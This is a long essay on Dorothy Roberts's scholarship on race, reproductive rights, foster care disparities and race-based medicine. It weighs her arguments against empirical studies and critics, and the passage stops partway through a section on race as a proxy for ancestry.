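# Dorothy Roberts: Her Career and Work on Race, Reproduction, Child Welfare and Medicine

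## Early career and the prosecution of pregnant drug users, 1977–1998

Dorothy Roberts (born 1956) is an American legal scholar and sociologist who argues that law, child protection and medicine in the United States punish or misclassify Black people. She taught at Rutgers University's law school in Newark from 1988 to 1998 and at Northwestern University from 1998 to 2012, and has since been a professor of law, sociology and Africana studies at the University of Pennsylvania. Her major books are *Killing the Black Body* (1997), on reproduction; *Shattered Bonds* (2001), on race in foster care; *Fatal Invention* (2011), on race in genetics and medicine; and *Torn Apart* (2022), which calls for dismantling the child welfare system. People find this last proposal the hardest to accept, and even the MacArthur Foundation's *Dorothy Roberts*, its profile for her 2024 fellowship, acknowledges that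 it unsettles some.

Much of Roberts's work concerns child protective services (CPS), the state and county agencies that investigate reports of child abuse and neglect and can ask a court to remove children. Removed children enter foster care, meaning state custody, whether they live with relatives, with a licensed family or in an institution. Neglect is the legal finding that a parent failed to meet a child's needs, as distinct from physical or sexual abuse. It was relevant to her work from the start of her career because prosecutors often treated drug use during pregnancy as child neglect.

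### From anthropology to law

Roberts grew up in Chicago with parents who studied interracial marriage. She majored in anthropology at Yale (BA 1977) and expected to teach it, but changed her mind in her last year. She told Huang and Hamidjaja in the interview *Dorothy Roberts* that she could not work out how to do social justice work with an anthropology doctorate, so she went to Harvard Law School, graduating in 1980.

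Roberts first worked for a year as a law clerk to Constance Baker Motley, a federal trial judge in New York and the first Black woman to argue before the Supreme Court. Motley asked her to draft an opinion in a case about two teenagers who wanted to marry without their parents' consent. Roberts reasoned from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision establishing a constitutional right to abortion, that the couple had a right to marry. According to a Harvard Law School profile, Motley replied, "Are you serious?" The appeals court would almost certainly reverse such a ruling, because existing doctrine gave the states broad authority over families. Roberts concluded that judges work under constraints that advocates and professors do not, and that she would rather argue for what the law could become. In her own constitutional arguments, she would still ask courts for rulings they were unlikely to grant.

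From 1981 to 1988 Roberts was a litigation associate at Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large New York firm. While there she heard about Angela Carder, a pregnant woman who was dying of cancer. In 1987 a Washington hospital performed a cesarean section on Carder under a court order. The baby died shortly after the operation, and Carder died two days later. An appeals court threw out the order in 1990. Roberts has said the case started her thinking about how pregnancy could be used as a reason to deny people their rights.

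She moved to Rutgers in 1988 and, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), became a full professor there in 1994. When she arrived, critical race theory, a school of legal scholarship about how law sustains racial hierarchy, was taking shape. She counts it among her main influences, along with Black feminism and feminist legal theory.

### The 1991 article

In 1989 newspapers began to report that prosecutors were charging women for using drugs, chiefly crack cocaine, while pregnant. Doretta Massardo McGinnis, then a law student, cited an estimate of eighteen pending cases in October of that year and an ACLU count of at least thirty-five early in 1990. Prosecutors usually had no statute that named the offense, so they charged women under other laws, such as those against criminal neglect, involuntary manslaughter and delivering drugs to a minor. Florida prosecutors convicted Jennifer Johnson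 of delivering cocaine to her babies through the umbilical cord in the seconds after each birth, before the cord was cut.

Roberts guessed at once that most of the defendants were Black, and the ACLU's records confirmed it. *Unshackling Black Motherhood* (1997) reports that 32 of the 52 women in cases documented by October 1990 were Black. By mid-1992, prosecutors in 24 states had brought more than 160 cases, about 75 percent of them against women of color. Senior colleagues at Rutgers advised Roberts to leave the subject until she had tenure, but she went ahead, and the *Harvard Law Review* published the article in May 1991.

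A tally of defendants cannot by itself show discrimination, because Black women might have used more drugs. The best evidence on whether they did came from a study in Pinellas County, Florida, that Ira Chasnoff, Harvey Landress and Mark Barrett published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. Florida required health workers to report mothers known to have used drugs or alcohol in pregnancy. Over six months, the researchers collected urine samples from women enrolling for prenatal care, 380 at the county's five public clinics and 335 at twelve private obstetric offices, and the laboratory tested the samples blind. The tests were positive for 15.4 percent of white women and 14.1 percent of Black women. Yet in the same months, Black women in the county were about ten times as likely as white women to be reported.

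Differences in which drugs the women used may explain part of the racial gap in reporting. Black women tested positive for cocaine more often than white women (7.5 percent against 1.8), while white women tested positive for marijuana more often (14.4 percent against 6.0). An official who worried mainly about cocaine would therefore have reported more Black women even without any racial motive. But a fourfold difference in cocaine use does not explain a tenfold difference in reports. The study measured reports to health authorities, not prosecutors' later decisions about whom to charge.

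Roberts's legal argument starts by redefining what was wrong with the prosecutions. Scholars had been weighing the state's interest in the fetus against the woman's interest in autonomy. According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Childbearing from the Perspective of Poor Black Women* (2014), Roberts's article finds two tensions in the prosecutions. The second is between two government responses to drug-exposed babies, helping women have healthy pregnancies and punishing them. These prosecutors had chosen punishment, and Roberts argued that they were punishing women for having their babies, since a pregnant addict faced the charge if she carried her pregnancy to term but not if she had an abortion.

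Roberts also made an equal protection argument under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court generally requires proof that officials intended to discriminate, and a racial disparity alone is rarely enough. Roberts considered the disparity alongside a long history of treating Black women as unfit mothers, and argued that the prosecutions both grew out of Black subordination and prolonged it. She preferred a standard based on whether a practice keeps a racial hierarchy in place. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires proof of a prosecutor's bad motive, but it was further from what federal judges were willing to apply.

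The third step is privacy, the right on which *Roe* rested. *Punishing Drug Addicts Who Have Babies* argues that this right protects a woman's autonomy over whether to bear a child and her freedom from invidious government standards about who may have one. Roberts also criticized the usual liberal understanding of privacy as being left alone by the state. Because being left alone does little for a poor addict who can find neither prenatal care nor a treatment program that takes pregnant women, Roberts wanted a right that obliges the government to act.

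Roberts joined the privacy and equality claims because neither was enough alone. A privacy claim that ignored race would have meant defending the defendants' "lifestyles" against government meddling, which Roberts thought was sure to fail, and it would not have explained why prosecutors had picked these women. With an equality claim alone, a state could have remedied selective prosecution by charging more white women. Together, the claims describe a single injury in which the state set a racial standard for childbearing.

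No appellate court adopted Roberts's racial argument. Judges freed almost all the women, but on narrower grounds. The Florida Supreme Court overturned Johnson's conviction in 1992 because the legislature had not intended "delivery" to include passing drugs through an umbilical cord. Other courts relied on due process or on privacy alone, and did not consider the defendants' race. Roberts argued in 1997 that the racial argument still mattered, even though lawyers kept winning without it, because such wins left the image of the degenerate Black mother untouched. She warned that prosecutions could return whenever a legislature rewrote its statute, and that hospitals and agencies could go on taking babies in the meantime. Prosecutions did return, as she had warned.

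### *Killing the Black Body*

The 1997 book grew out of the historical part of the article. In it, Roberts argues that control over Black women's childbearing has been central to racial oppression in America since slavery, and that a definition of reproductive freedom built around abortion leaves out most of this history, in which those in power forced some births and prevented others.

Slave owners forced enslaved women to bear children because they owned the children and profited from them. Roberts describes owners who made a pregnant woman lie face down with her belly in a hole, dug to protect the fetus while she was whipped. She reads this as an early example of setting a woman's interests against those of her fetus, as she believed the prosecutions of pregnant crack users also did.

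In the twentieth century, Black women were instead pressured not to have children. Roberts traces the birth control movement's alliance with eugenicists and the sterilization of Black women, often without real consent, into the 1970s. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked an X on a form that she believed was for contraceptive shots.

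Her contemporary cases are less stark and more open to dispute. Norplant, a contraceptive implant approved in the United States in 1990, lasted five years, and only a clinician could remove it. Within days of its approval, a *Philadelphia Inquirer* editorial proposed incentives for women on welfare to accept it. Some judges made it a condition of probation, and *Race, Reproduction, and Constitutional Law* mentions politicians who wanted to require it of mothers on welfare. Many states also enacted family caps, which denied extra benefits for a child born to a mother already receiving public assistance. Supporters had a respectable argument that a family on welfare should not get more money when a baby arrives, since a working couple gets no raise. Roberts replied that the extra payment was too small to induce anyone to have a child, that the loss fell on the child, and that the policy was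 popular because of a stereotype of Black women breeding for money.

The book is part of the reproductive justice movement, whose name was coined by a group of Black women in 1994. Its advocates hold that reproductive freedom includes having and raising children, and the social conditions this requires, as well as avoiding childbirth. Roberts says she could not have written the book without working alongside the movement's grassroots activists.

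Reviewers mostly admired it. Susan L. Smith, in the history of science journal *Isis*, wanted more examples of Black women resisting and found some of the earlier history familiar. Zivi (2000) made a deeper criticism in *Who Is the Guilty Party?*, arguing that Roberts had exposed the racial and class assumptions in ideas of motherhood but had not questioned her own notion of reproductive liberty enough.

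John Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, held the rival view. In *Children of Choice* (1994) he defended procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have offspring. He gave it presumptive priority, so anyone who wants to restrict it must show that its exercise would do substantial harm. He was thinking chiefly of new reproductive technologies such as in vitro fertilization. Robertson considered the right negative, meaning that it forbids interference but entitles nobody to money or medical care, so a state that declines to raise a welfare check has not infringed it. Roberts reviewed the book in 1995 under the title "Social Justice, Procreative Liberty and the Limits of Liberal Theory". She objected that protecting people only from interference helps a couple who can pay for fertility treatment but has little to offer a woman whose infertility comes from an untreated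 infection. In *Killing the Black Body* she suggested that money spent on in vitro fertilization would help more women if it were used to prevent common causes of infertility, such as chlamydia.

Robertson's position is stronger than Roberts allows. A strong presumption against interference protects unpopular people, and it would have stopped the sterilizations and the compulsory Norplant schemes without requiring judges to decide what racial justice demands. Once courts may weigh the social consequences of reproductive choices, they may not weigh them as Roberts would. Courts can also enforce a negative right by blocking government action, whereas treatment clinics need funding. Robertson also had a direct answer to the first step of the 1991 article. He argued that someone who decides to bear a child takes on duties toward that child, and that the liberty to procreate does not include a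 liberty to injure. Only parents can break child neglect laws, yet nobody concludes that those laws punish parenthood.

That answer seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the harm was real, whether threats reduced it, or why those particular women were threatened. These are empirical questions, and much of the evidence comes from South Carolina.

### South Carolina and the courts

In 1989 a nurse at the Medical University of South Carolina, a public hospital in Charleston with mostly poor and minority patients, told the local prosecutor, Charles Condon, that she was seeing more crack use among pregnant women. Within two months the hospital had a policy of testing patients without their consent and passing the results to the police. At first officers arrested women who tested positive when they gave birth. Later, women could choose treatment, and police arrested those who refused it, failed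 it or tested positive again. Condon said the program needed "a real and very firm stick" as well as a carrot. By Roberts's account, police arrested 42 patients under it, 41 of them Black, some in handcuffs and leg shackles within hours or days of delivery.

The argument for compulsory treatment is strongest when a woman is plainly in danger and treatment is available. City Journal's *What About the Children* describes such a case in New York. Police arrested a pregnant woman called Tanya on New Year's Day 1993 for smoking crack and trying to set fire to a shelter. She entered treatment voluntarily, then demanded her release a month before the baby was due. The hospital refused under a city policy that allowed involuntary commitment, but a judge released her. Two years later the same judge barred such commitments statewide, finding the evidence of harm from prenatal cocaine too weak to justify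 taking away a mother's liberty. Someone could disagree with the judge without holding any view about Black mothers.

Later research supported the judge. Michele Goodwin, a law professor, cites a review of 36 studies in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that found prenatal crack exposure less harmful than people had claimed. The lawyer Lynn Paltrow argued in *Punishing Women for Their Behavior During Pregnancy* that punishment undermines the health of both women and children. The worry is that a patient who expects her doctor to call the police will stay away.

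In *Whitner v. State* (1997), South Carolina's highest court upheld Cornelia Whitner's conviction for criminal child neglect. She had pleaded guilty after her baby was born with traces of cocaine, and a judge had sentenced her to eight years in prison. The court reasoned that a viable fetus, one able to survive outside the womb, counts as a "child" under the state's child endangerment law. In 2001, South Carolina prosecutors won a conviction for homicide by child abuse against Regina McKnight, a Black woman who had used cocaine and suffered a stillbirth. She spent several years in prison. Roberts told an audience at Harvard Law School that McKnight was released only after a new lawyer showed that her earlier lawyers had never properly contested the testimony on what caused the stillbirth.

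The Charleston policy reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). The justices held, six to three, that a public hospital may not test patients without their consent to gather evidence for the police, because such testing is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Once again the women won on grounds unrelated to race. The ruling limited how the state could collect evidence but did not overturn *Whitner*.

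### Prosecutions since 2022

Pregnancy Justice, a nonprofit that defends pregnant people against pregnancy-related charges, reports in *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2024) that researchers documented more than 1,800 such prosecutions from 1973 to June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Its newest count, released in October 2026, found 902 women facing 955 charges in 23 states in the first three years after *Dobbs*. According to the Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026), 876 of the charges were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment. There were 871 allegations of substance use, and only 13 allegations related to obtaining, seeking or researching an abortion. South Carolina (381), Oklahoma (222) and Alabama (204) account for nearly nine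 in ten of the cases.

It is unclear how much of this is an increase, because Pregnancy Justice warned in 2024 that it was searching harder than earlier researchers had and was still missing cases. In South Carolina, for example, either prosecutions jumped in the third year or researchers found many older cases late. Pregnancy Justice's interim count, *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), reported 412 cases in the first two years, 304 of them in Alabama and Oklahoma, so South Carolina can have had no more than 108. The legal tools predate *Dobbs*. The charges rest mainly on long-standing criminal statutes, as Walker (2026) notes in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs*, and courts in all three leading states had already accepted some version of the idea behind *Whitner*.

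The racial pattern has changed a great deal. Of the 412 defendants in the interim count, court and police records listed 280 as white and 63 as Black. Women of color made up about a quarter of those whose race was recorded, compared with the three-quarters Roberts gave for 1992, and methamphetamine had replaced crack as the most common drug. An equal protection claim like hers would be much harder to bring against these prosecutions. The later cases give more support to her point about punishment without help. At least 315 of the 412 defendants were poor, and 378 of the 441 charges required no proof that the woman had harmed anyone.

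Race still seems to matter earlier in the process. In July 2026 the Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organization, analyzed child welfare data from eight states. Mothers of Black newborns were more likely than mothers of white newborns to be referred to the police over alleged drug use, according to CBS News' *Moms of Black babies more likely to be flagged to police*, and the referrals often began with unreliable hospital drug tests. CPS was involved in 217 of the 412 interim cases. Roberts had come across that connection in the 1990s, when she found that far more Black mothers were losing newborns to CPS than facing charges, and it became the subject of her second book.

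## Northwestern and race in foster care, 1998–2012

Roberts joined Northwestern's law school in July 1998, after visiting for a semester the year before. She also became a fellow of the university's Institute for Policy Research, with courtesy appointments in sociology and African American studies, and in 2002 the law school named her Kirkland & Ellis Professor. She spent that academic year on a Fulbright fellowship at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad and Tobago, and later co-edited a book on gender and HIV in the Caribbean. She also wrote *Fatal Invention*, on race in science, while at Northwestern, but for most of these years her main subject was child protective services.

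The job put her in Chicago, where nearly all the children in foster care were Black. She spent long hours in the city's dependency court, where judges decide what happens to children whom CPS has removed. She told Harvard Law School that "every single one" of the families she saw there who had lost children was Black. She also got to know Black mothers who had lost their children and were starting to organize. She drew on their stories, her court observations and national data in *Shattered Bonds: The Color of Child Welfare* (2001). She later discussed the book on programs including National Public Radio's *Tavis Smiley Show* and Fox's *The O'Reilly Factor*.

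### The argument of *Shattered Bonds*

Most children enter foster care because of neglect, but Roberts argues that caseworkers often mistake poverty for neglect when parents cannot pay for childcare, a doctor or a decent apartment. As a contrast, she has described how her son's teacher threatened to send a truancy officer when he missed school to travel with her, then changed her tone on learning that Roberts taught at Northwestern.

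Federal data support part of this. *The AFCARS Dashboard*, from the Children's Bureau, lists neglect as a reason for 55 percent of entries to foster care in the year to September 2025, physical abuse for 13 percent and sexual abuse for 4 percent. A case can have several reasons. But caseworkers cited inadequate housing in only 10 percent of entries and homelessness in 4 percent, compared with 29 percent for a caretaker's drug use. Much of what leads to removal therefore goes beyond a lack of money, although money would pay for an addicted parent's treatment and for child care.

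The second step is the government's response to a family in trouble. In *How I Became a Family Policing Abolitionist*, her keynote for the twentieth anniversary of *Shattered Bonds*, Roberts (2021) recalls that public agencies used to provide services to children at home. As Black children began to fill the caseloads in the 1960s, agencies turned to removing children instead, and the foster care population later more than doubled in less than fifteen years. *Shattered Bonds* put the system's cost at $10 billion a year. *Foreword*, Polikoff and Spinak's (2021) introduction to the anniversary symposium, put it at $33 billion by 2018. The two law professors also complain that states give strangers far more money to raise a poor woman's children than they would ever give her.

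Finally, Roberts argues that removals harm Black people as a group. When CPS concentrates on certain neighborhoods, it affects even families who never lose a child, because parents there know that a teacher or nurse may report them. "The Racial Geography of Child Welfare" (2008) explores this effect through a small interview study of Black women in Woodlawn, a Chicago neighborhood. The women said that the agency's involvement weakened parents' authority and made neighbors distrust one another, but also that people in the neighborhood relied on the agency for money. That reliance complicates Roberts's picture of the agency as an unwanted intruder.

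Roberts believed that Americans tolerated this because so many of the children were Black. She was already calling for abolition in 2001, but she still imagined that a better state system would replace the old one.

### How large the gap is

When Roberts wrote the book, more than half a million children were in foster care. Black children made up nearly half of them but less than a fifth of all American children. Researchers use the term racial disproportionality when a racial group's share of children in the system differs from its share of all children.

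Comparing the two shares understates the difference in risk. If Black children are 50 percent of the caseload and 20 percent of the population, their relative rate is 50/20, or 2.5. All other children are the remaining 50 percent of the caseload but 80 percent of the population, so their rate is 50/80, or 0.625. With these shares, a Black child is four times as likely as other children to be in foster care (2.5/0.625). Roberts gave the same figure for Black children compared with white children.

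The gap is now about half that size. On September 30, 2025, there were 331,747 children in foster care, 25 percent of them Black. The rate was 7.35 per 1,000 for Black children and 3.50 for white children, a ratio of 2.1. Native American children had the highest rate, 13.36, and Hispanic children had a rate of 3.06. Some of the apparent fall since 2001 may come from changes in classification, because the current figures count children of two or more races as a separate group, with a rate of 7.81.

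Single-day counts don't show how many children pass through the system as they grow up. Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023) reports an estimate by Hyunil Kim and colleagues that CPS will investigate the families of 53 percent of Black children and 28 percent of white children before they turn 18. Roberts cites a 2014 study for the corresponding risk of foster care, about 11 percent for Black children, 5 percent for white children and 15 percent for Native children. The table also includes current rates, and rates of substantiated maltreatment (cases that CPS investigated and confirmed) from the federal series *FAM7.A Child maltreatment*.

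| Measure | Black children | White children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS investigation by age 18 | 53% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Substantiated maltreatment, per 1,000 (2022) | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Entry to foster care, per 1,000 (2025) | 3.87 | 2.04 | 1.9 |
| In foster care, per 1,000 (September 2025) | 7.35 | 3.50 | 2.1 |
| Any time in foster care by age 18 | 11% | 5% | 2.2 |

Most of the gap between Black and white children already exists at the investigation stage. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, found the same in most foster care systems, where investigators removed Black and white children at similar rates once they had opened a case. The Black-white ratio is slightly higher among children in care than among children entering it, probably because Black children stay longer.

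### Bias or risk

These figures don't show why CPS investigates so many Black families. Much maltreatment is hidden, so it is hard to compare reports with the amount that occurs. The National Incidence Study, a series of federal surveys, is designed to estimate that amount. *NIS interpretations* (Drake and Jonson-Reid, 2010) notes that people had presented the 1986 and 1993 rounds as showing that Black and white children suffer maltreatment at equal rates. Equal rates would suggest that the excess of Black children in CPS reflects bias. But the next round, using data from 2006, put the rate for Black children at 49.6 per 1,000, 73 percent higher than the rate of 28.6 for white children. The surveys are imprecise, so the earlier rounds could easily have missed a real difference, and the size of the later difference is also uncertain.

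Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, is one of the best-known critics of the bias explanation. She told Reuters that there was no good evidence that CPS was removing Black children because of bias, and that the cause was "higher rates of actual maltreatment of serious nature" (Joelving, 2011). If she is right, a campaign to reduce the number of Black children in foster care could leave some of them in danger, and its money should go to preventing maltreatment instead.

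Bartholet was responding to a study by Brett Drake, a professor of social work at Washington University in St. Louis. Because nobody could measure maltreatment directly, Drake, Jolley and colleagues (2011), in *Racial Bias in Child Protection?*, looked at problems whose recorded rates could not be inflated by a teacher's or caseworker's prejudice. The Black rate divided by the white rate was 2.37 for infant mortality, 1.92 for low birth weight, 2.56 for very premature birth and 2.87 for poverty. For substantiated maltreatment it was 1.84, lower than any of these. If bias were greatly inflating the child protective services figures, the maltreatment ratio should have been higher than the others. The researchers did not rule out bias, but they concluded that it was not a large-scale cause of the gap.

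Infant mortality is an imperfect measure of neglect because it also depends on medical care and the mother's health. The study's figure for infants killed by maltreatment (2.40) reflects maltreatment more directly, but such killings are rare and very different from most CPS cases.

I find the Hispanic figures more telling.

Hispanic families were 2.70 times as likely as white families to be poor, almost as likely as Black families, but their rate of substantiated maltreatment was only 1.13 times the white rate. If caseworkers simply treated poverty as neglect, the Hispanic rate should be nearly as high as the Black rate. Hispanic infant mortality, which caseworkers don't influence, was also close to the white rate, at 1.05 times. This weakens a possible reply in Roberts's defense, that caseworkers punish Black poverty in particular.

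Twelve years later Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, using national data for 2005 to 2019. Black children were less than twice as likely as white children to be the subject of a CPS report, while the Black-white ratios for child poverty and other social risks ranged from 2 to about 3. The team also followed children after a report, adjusting for age, sex, type of allegation, who made the report and the typical income of the child's racial group in the county. Black children's odds of entering foster care were 21 percent higher than white children's in 2007 but 22 percent lower by 2017. The researchers acknowledge that CPS may receive too many reports about children of every race, but they found no sign that any excess was concentrated among Black children.

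### Whether adjusting for poverty hides discrimination

A serious objection to adjusting for income is that it can hide part of the racial gap. If CPS watches poor families more closely than richer families whose children are in equal danger, Black families come under this extra scrutiny more often because they are more likely to be poor. A study that compares only equally poor families leaves this scrutiny out of the gap, even though it is part of what Black families experience. Economists call this included variable bias. The first step in Roberts's argument is that CPS treats poverty as a fault, so a study that holds poverty constant cannot refute her.

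Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, avoided the problem by comparing how often CPS placed Black and white children who had the same potential for future maltreatment if left at home. They measured this potential mainly by whether CPS opened another investigation within six months. Nobody can observe that for a child who has gone into foster care, so the economists worked out two extremes. Either all the children in foster care would have come back to CPS's attention had they stayed home, or they would have done so only as often as the children who did stay. Because only 6.2 percent of investigated children enter foster care, the extremes are not far apart.

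Between 2008 and 2020, 6.9 percent of investigated Black children entered foster care, compared with 5.8 percent of white children. Yet among those left at home, CPS investigated white children again slightly more often (17.0 percent versus 15.3). The economists estimated a placement gap of 1.22 percentage points between Black and white children at equal risk. That is about a fifth of the white placement rate and 42 percent larger than the gap they found by the usual method of adjusting for observed traits. The equal-risk gap shrank from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020.

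A companion study, *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), analyzed more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan, using the fact that chance largely determines which call screener and which investigator handle a case. It found that a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child at the same risk. It attributed up to 19 percent of that difference to the screeners and the rest to the investigators.

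These results support Roberts on unequal treatment, but they fit less well with her account of the harm. Nationally, the gap was 3.6 points among children likely to suffer further maltreatment and 0.69 among the others. The economists suggest that CPS may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes, in which case the disparity partly reflects better protection for Black children. The exact figures depend on how they averaged their two extremes, but the Michigan study found the same pattern by another method. More removals would help those white children only if foster care is better for them than staying home, and studies of its long-term effects have had conflicting results.

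The national study also conflicts with Drake's 2023 findings, even before any adjustment. Drake's team found that by the end of the period they studied, Black children were slightly less likely than white children to enter foster care after a report, whereas Baron and colleagues found that they were still more likely to in 2020. Both teams used the same federal database but defined race differently, which probably explains some of the conflict. Drake's team counted only non-Hispanic children recorded solely as Black, while Baron and colleagues counted any child recorded as Black, including multiracial children, who have a high rate of foster care.

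On this evidence, discrimination by CPS is real but accounts for the smaller part of the national gap. A Black child is about twice as likely as a white child to enter foster care, and a difference of a fifth after investigation is too small to explain that. Most of the gap arises earlier, when someone decides to call CPS and a screener decides whether to act. The best available evidence on the callers is still Drake's comparison with other harms. Roberts objects to a system that responds to poor families' problems by threatening to take their children, so her case does not depend on caseworkers being prejudiced. A finding that Black families have more of those problems does not make removal the right response. Her critics agree with some of this. A Brown School summary, *Data Show Disparities in Referrals to Child Protective Services*, lists material assistance to families among the policies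 that Drake's team recommends.

### The Braam panel

Roberts also spent nine years on a panel of five outside experts that supervised reforms to foster care in Washington State. In 1998 children's advocates had sued the state's Department of Social and Health Services on behalf of foster children, including Jessica Braam, whom the department had moved among more than thirty foster homes. The two sides set up the panel when they settled in 2004, and Roberts was among the members the children's lawyers chose.

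The panel's plan, issued in February 2006, covered six areas: placement stability, mental health, training and information for foster parents, unsafe or inappropriate placements, the separation of siblings, and services to adolescents (National Center for Youth Law, 2006). For each area, the panel set outcomes, yearly benchmarks and steps the department had to take, then checked its progress. State officials thought the grading too harsh. Cheryl Stephani, who ran the state's Children's Administration, told The Spokesman-Review that pass-fail grades gave no credit for gradual improvement.

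The panel held its last meeting in June 2013, a year after Roberts left Northwestern for Penn. According to KNKX's *Foster care reform oversight panel disbands* (2013), the lawyers who had brought the case considered the system vastly improved. But Roberts recalled in 2021 that, after dozens of meetings, the panel had measured "some progress on some of the measures" but had failed to fix the long list of problems that harmed children in the state's custody.

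The lawyers had sued over how the state treated children in its care and could judge the result by that standard, but Roberts had come to doubt that many of those children should have been in care at all. None of the six areas dealt with how many children the state removed, or with their race, so the panel's record provides little evidence about whether reform can reduce racial disproportionality. Washington has since made reducing it an explicit aim, and the DCYF Oversight Board (2025), which monitors the department now responsible for foster care, lists it among eighteen priority outcomes.

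Nationally, the number of children in foster care has fallen and the gap between Black and white children has narrowed, which is evidence that the system can change. Roberts credits agencies with the drop in numbers but objects that they have meanwhile extended their reach through investigations and compulsory services. She came to believe that reforms like the ones she had supervised could strengthen the system, and in *Torn Apart* she gave up on reforming it.

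## Penn and race in genetics and medicine, 2011–2026

While still on the Braam panel, Roberts was studying how scientists and drug companies use race. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded this work between 2006 and 2012, and its main product was *Fatal Invention* (2011).

### The thesis of *Fatal Invention*

Roberts writes in the preface that race "is a political category that has been disguised as a biological one." In her view, race exists because governments created it by sorting people into groups with different rights, and it affects people's health because of how others treat them.

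The historical part of the argument, which Jacobs summarizes in a profile for *The Pennsylvania Gazette*, begins in colonial Virginia. Planters there at first treated African and white indentured laborers similarly. After both groups joined Bacon's Rebellion in 1676, lawmakers separated them, and by 1700 Africans and their children were property for life. Naturalists later ranked the groups that the law had separated, including Samuel George Morton, a Penn graduate who ranked them by skull size.

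An ugly origin does not prove that a category is useless to biologists, so Roberts also argues from genetics in the book. She points out that any two people share more than 99.9 percent of their DNA, and that genetic differences among people of one race are much larger than the average differences between races. Africans are the most genetically diverse people because humans have lived in Africa longest, yet American medicine puts most people of African descent in a single category. Roberts argues that the Human Genome Project strengthened the idea of biological race, which many had expected it to end, as researchers searched the small fraction of DNA that varies between people for racial differences and companies sold race-specific drugs and ancestry tests.

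She thinks this does two kinds of harm. The first is misdiagnosis. Doctors missed a Black girl's cystic fibrosis for years because they believed Black people never had it, until someone recognized the disease from an X-ray without knowing whose it was. The second is political, since people who think a health gap is genetic see no reason to improve housing or medical care. Roberts cites a 2008 study of Medicare claims in which Black patients in Louisiana and Mississippi had legs amputated at five times the rate of white patients. Good care for diabetes and blocked arteries prevents many such amputations.

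### The heart drug BiDil

Race-based medicine uses a patient's race as a biological guide to diagnosis or treatment. Roberts's main example is BiDil, a heart failure pill that combines two old generic drugs, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, which relax the blood vessels. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for patients who identify as Black, making it the first drug the agency had approved for a single race.

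Before BiDil became a drug for Black patients, researchers tested the combination on veterans of all races. It reduced deaths, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. In a second trial, 25 percent of the patients taking it died within two years, compared with 18 percent of those taking enalapril. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* (2025) recounts that ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes enalapril, then became the standard treatment.

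The FDA rejected BiDil in 1997. According to Scientific American's *Race in a Bottle*, most of the doctors on the review panel thought the drug worked, but the veterans' trials weren't designed to meet the agency's statistical standards. The company behind the drug let the patent, which had ten years left, go back to its inventor, the cardiologist Jay Cohn. Cohn and his colleagues then reanalyzed the old data by race and reported that Black patients had done especially well. A new patent, on using the drug to treat Black patients, ran until 2020, thirteen years past the first patent's expiry.

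The reanalysis was weak evidence. *Fatal Invention* points out that only 49 Black and 132 white patients had taken the combination in the first trial, and Diggit Magazine's *BiDil and race-based medicine* repeats the point. When researchers divide a small trial into smaller groups after it ends, they can easily mistake chance for a racial difference.

Ann Taylor and colleagues reported the new, much better trial in *Combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine in blacks with heart failure* (2004). They randomly gave 1,050 Black patients with advanced heart failure either BiDil or a placebo, on top of their usual drugs. They stopped the trial early because 10.2 percent of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2 percent of the BiDil group. That is about one life saved for every 25 patients treated. First hospital admissions for heart failure were also lower, at 16.4 percent on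 BiDil compared with 22.4 percent on placebo.

Roberts accepts that BiDil worked for these patients, but she objects that all of them were Black. The trial compared the drug with a placebo and could not compare Black patients with anyone else. To show that race changes the drug's effect, the researchers would have had to enroll people of several races and find a bigger benefit in one group than in another.

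The trial's defenders could answer that proving a racial difference takes a far larger study than proving that a drug works, and that the earlier data, though thin, pointed to Black patients. Black Americans also tend to develop heart failure younger. Those are good reasons for running the trial, but they don't justify the label. For decades the FDA had approved drugs for everyone after trials in mostly white patients, and by the same reasoning, results from Black patients should apply to white patients too.

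Roberts was more concerned with the politics of race-based medicine than with the statistics. In *What's Wrong with Race-Based Medicine?* (2011), she complained that advocates promoted race-specific drugs as a remedy for health disparities, then told critics to put social justice aside for the sake of minority health. She predicted that marketing drugs by race would widen the disparities, which she attributed mainly to social inequality. It is hard to say whether she was right, because BiDil sold badly and few companies went on to market other drugs by race. Doctors are still divided. Nearly half of the 81 cardiologists interviewed for *Cardiologists' Perspectives on Race-Based Drug Labels and Prescribing* (2019) were skeptical of race-based labels or strongly disapproved of them, yet the 2022 American guideline on heart failure still recommends the drug combination in BiDil specifically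 for Black patients with advanced symptoms.

### Race as a proxy for ancestry

The geneticist Neil Risch and the physician Esteban Burchard made the best-known case for keeping race in medical research, in articles of 2002 and 2003. They argued that populations that lived apart on different continents came to differ in how often they carry certain gene variants, some of which affect disease or the response to drugs, and that a patient's self-reported race is an inexpensive guide to continental ancestry. They also worried that if researchers stopped recording race, they would go on missing variants that matter to people who aren't white, because most people in genetic studies were white. In *Is Race-Based Medicine Good for Us?* (2008), Roberts quotes Burchard as saying, "We do see racial differences between populations".

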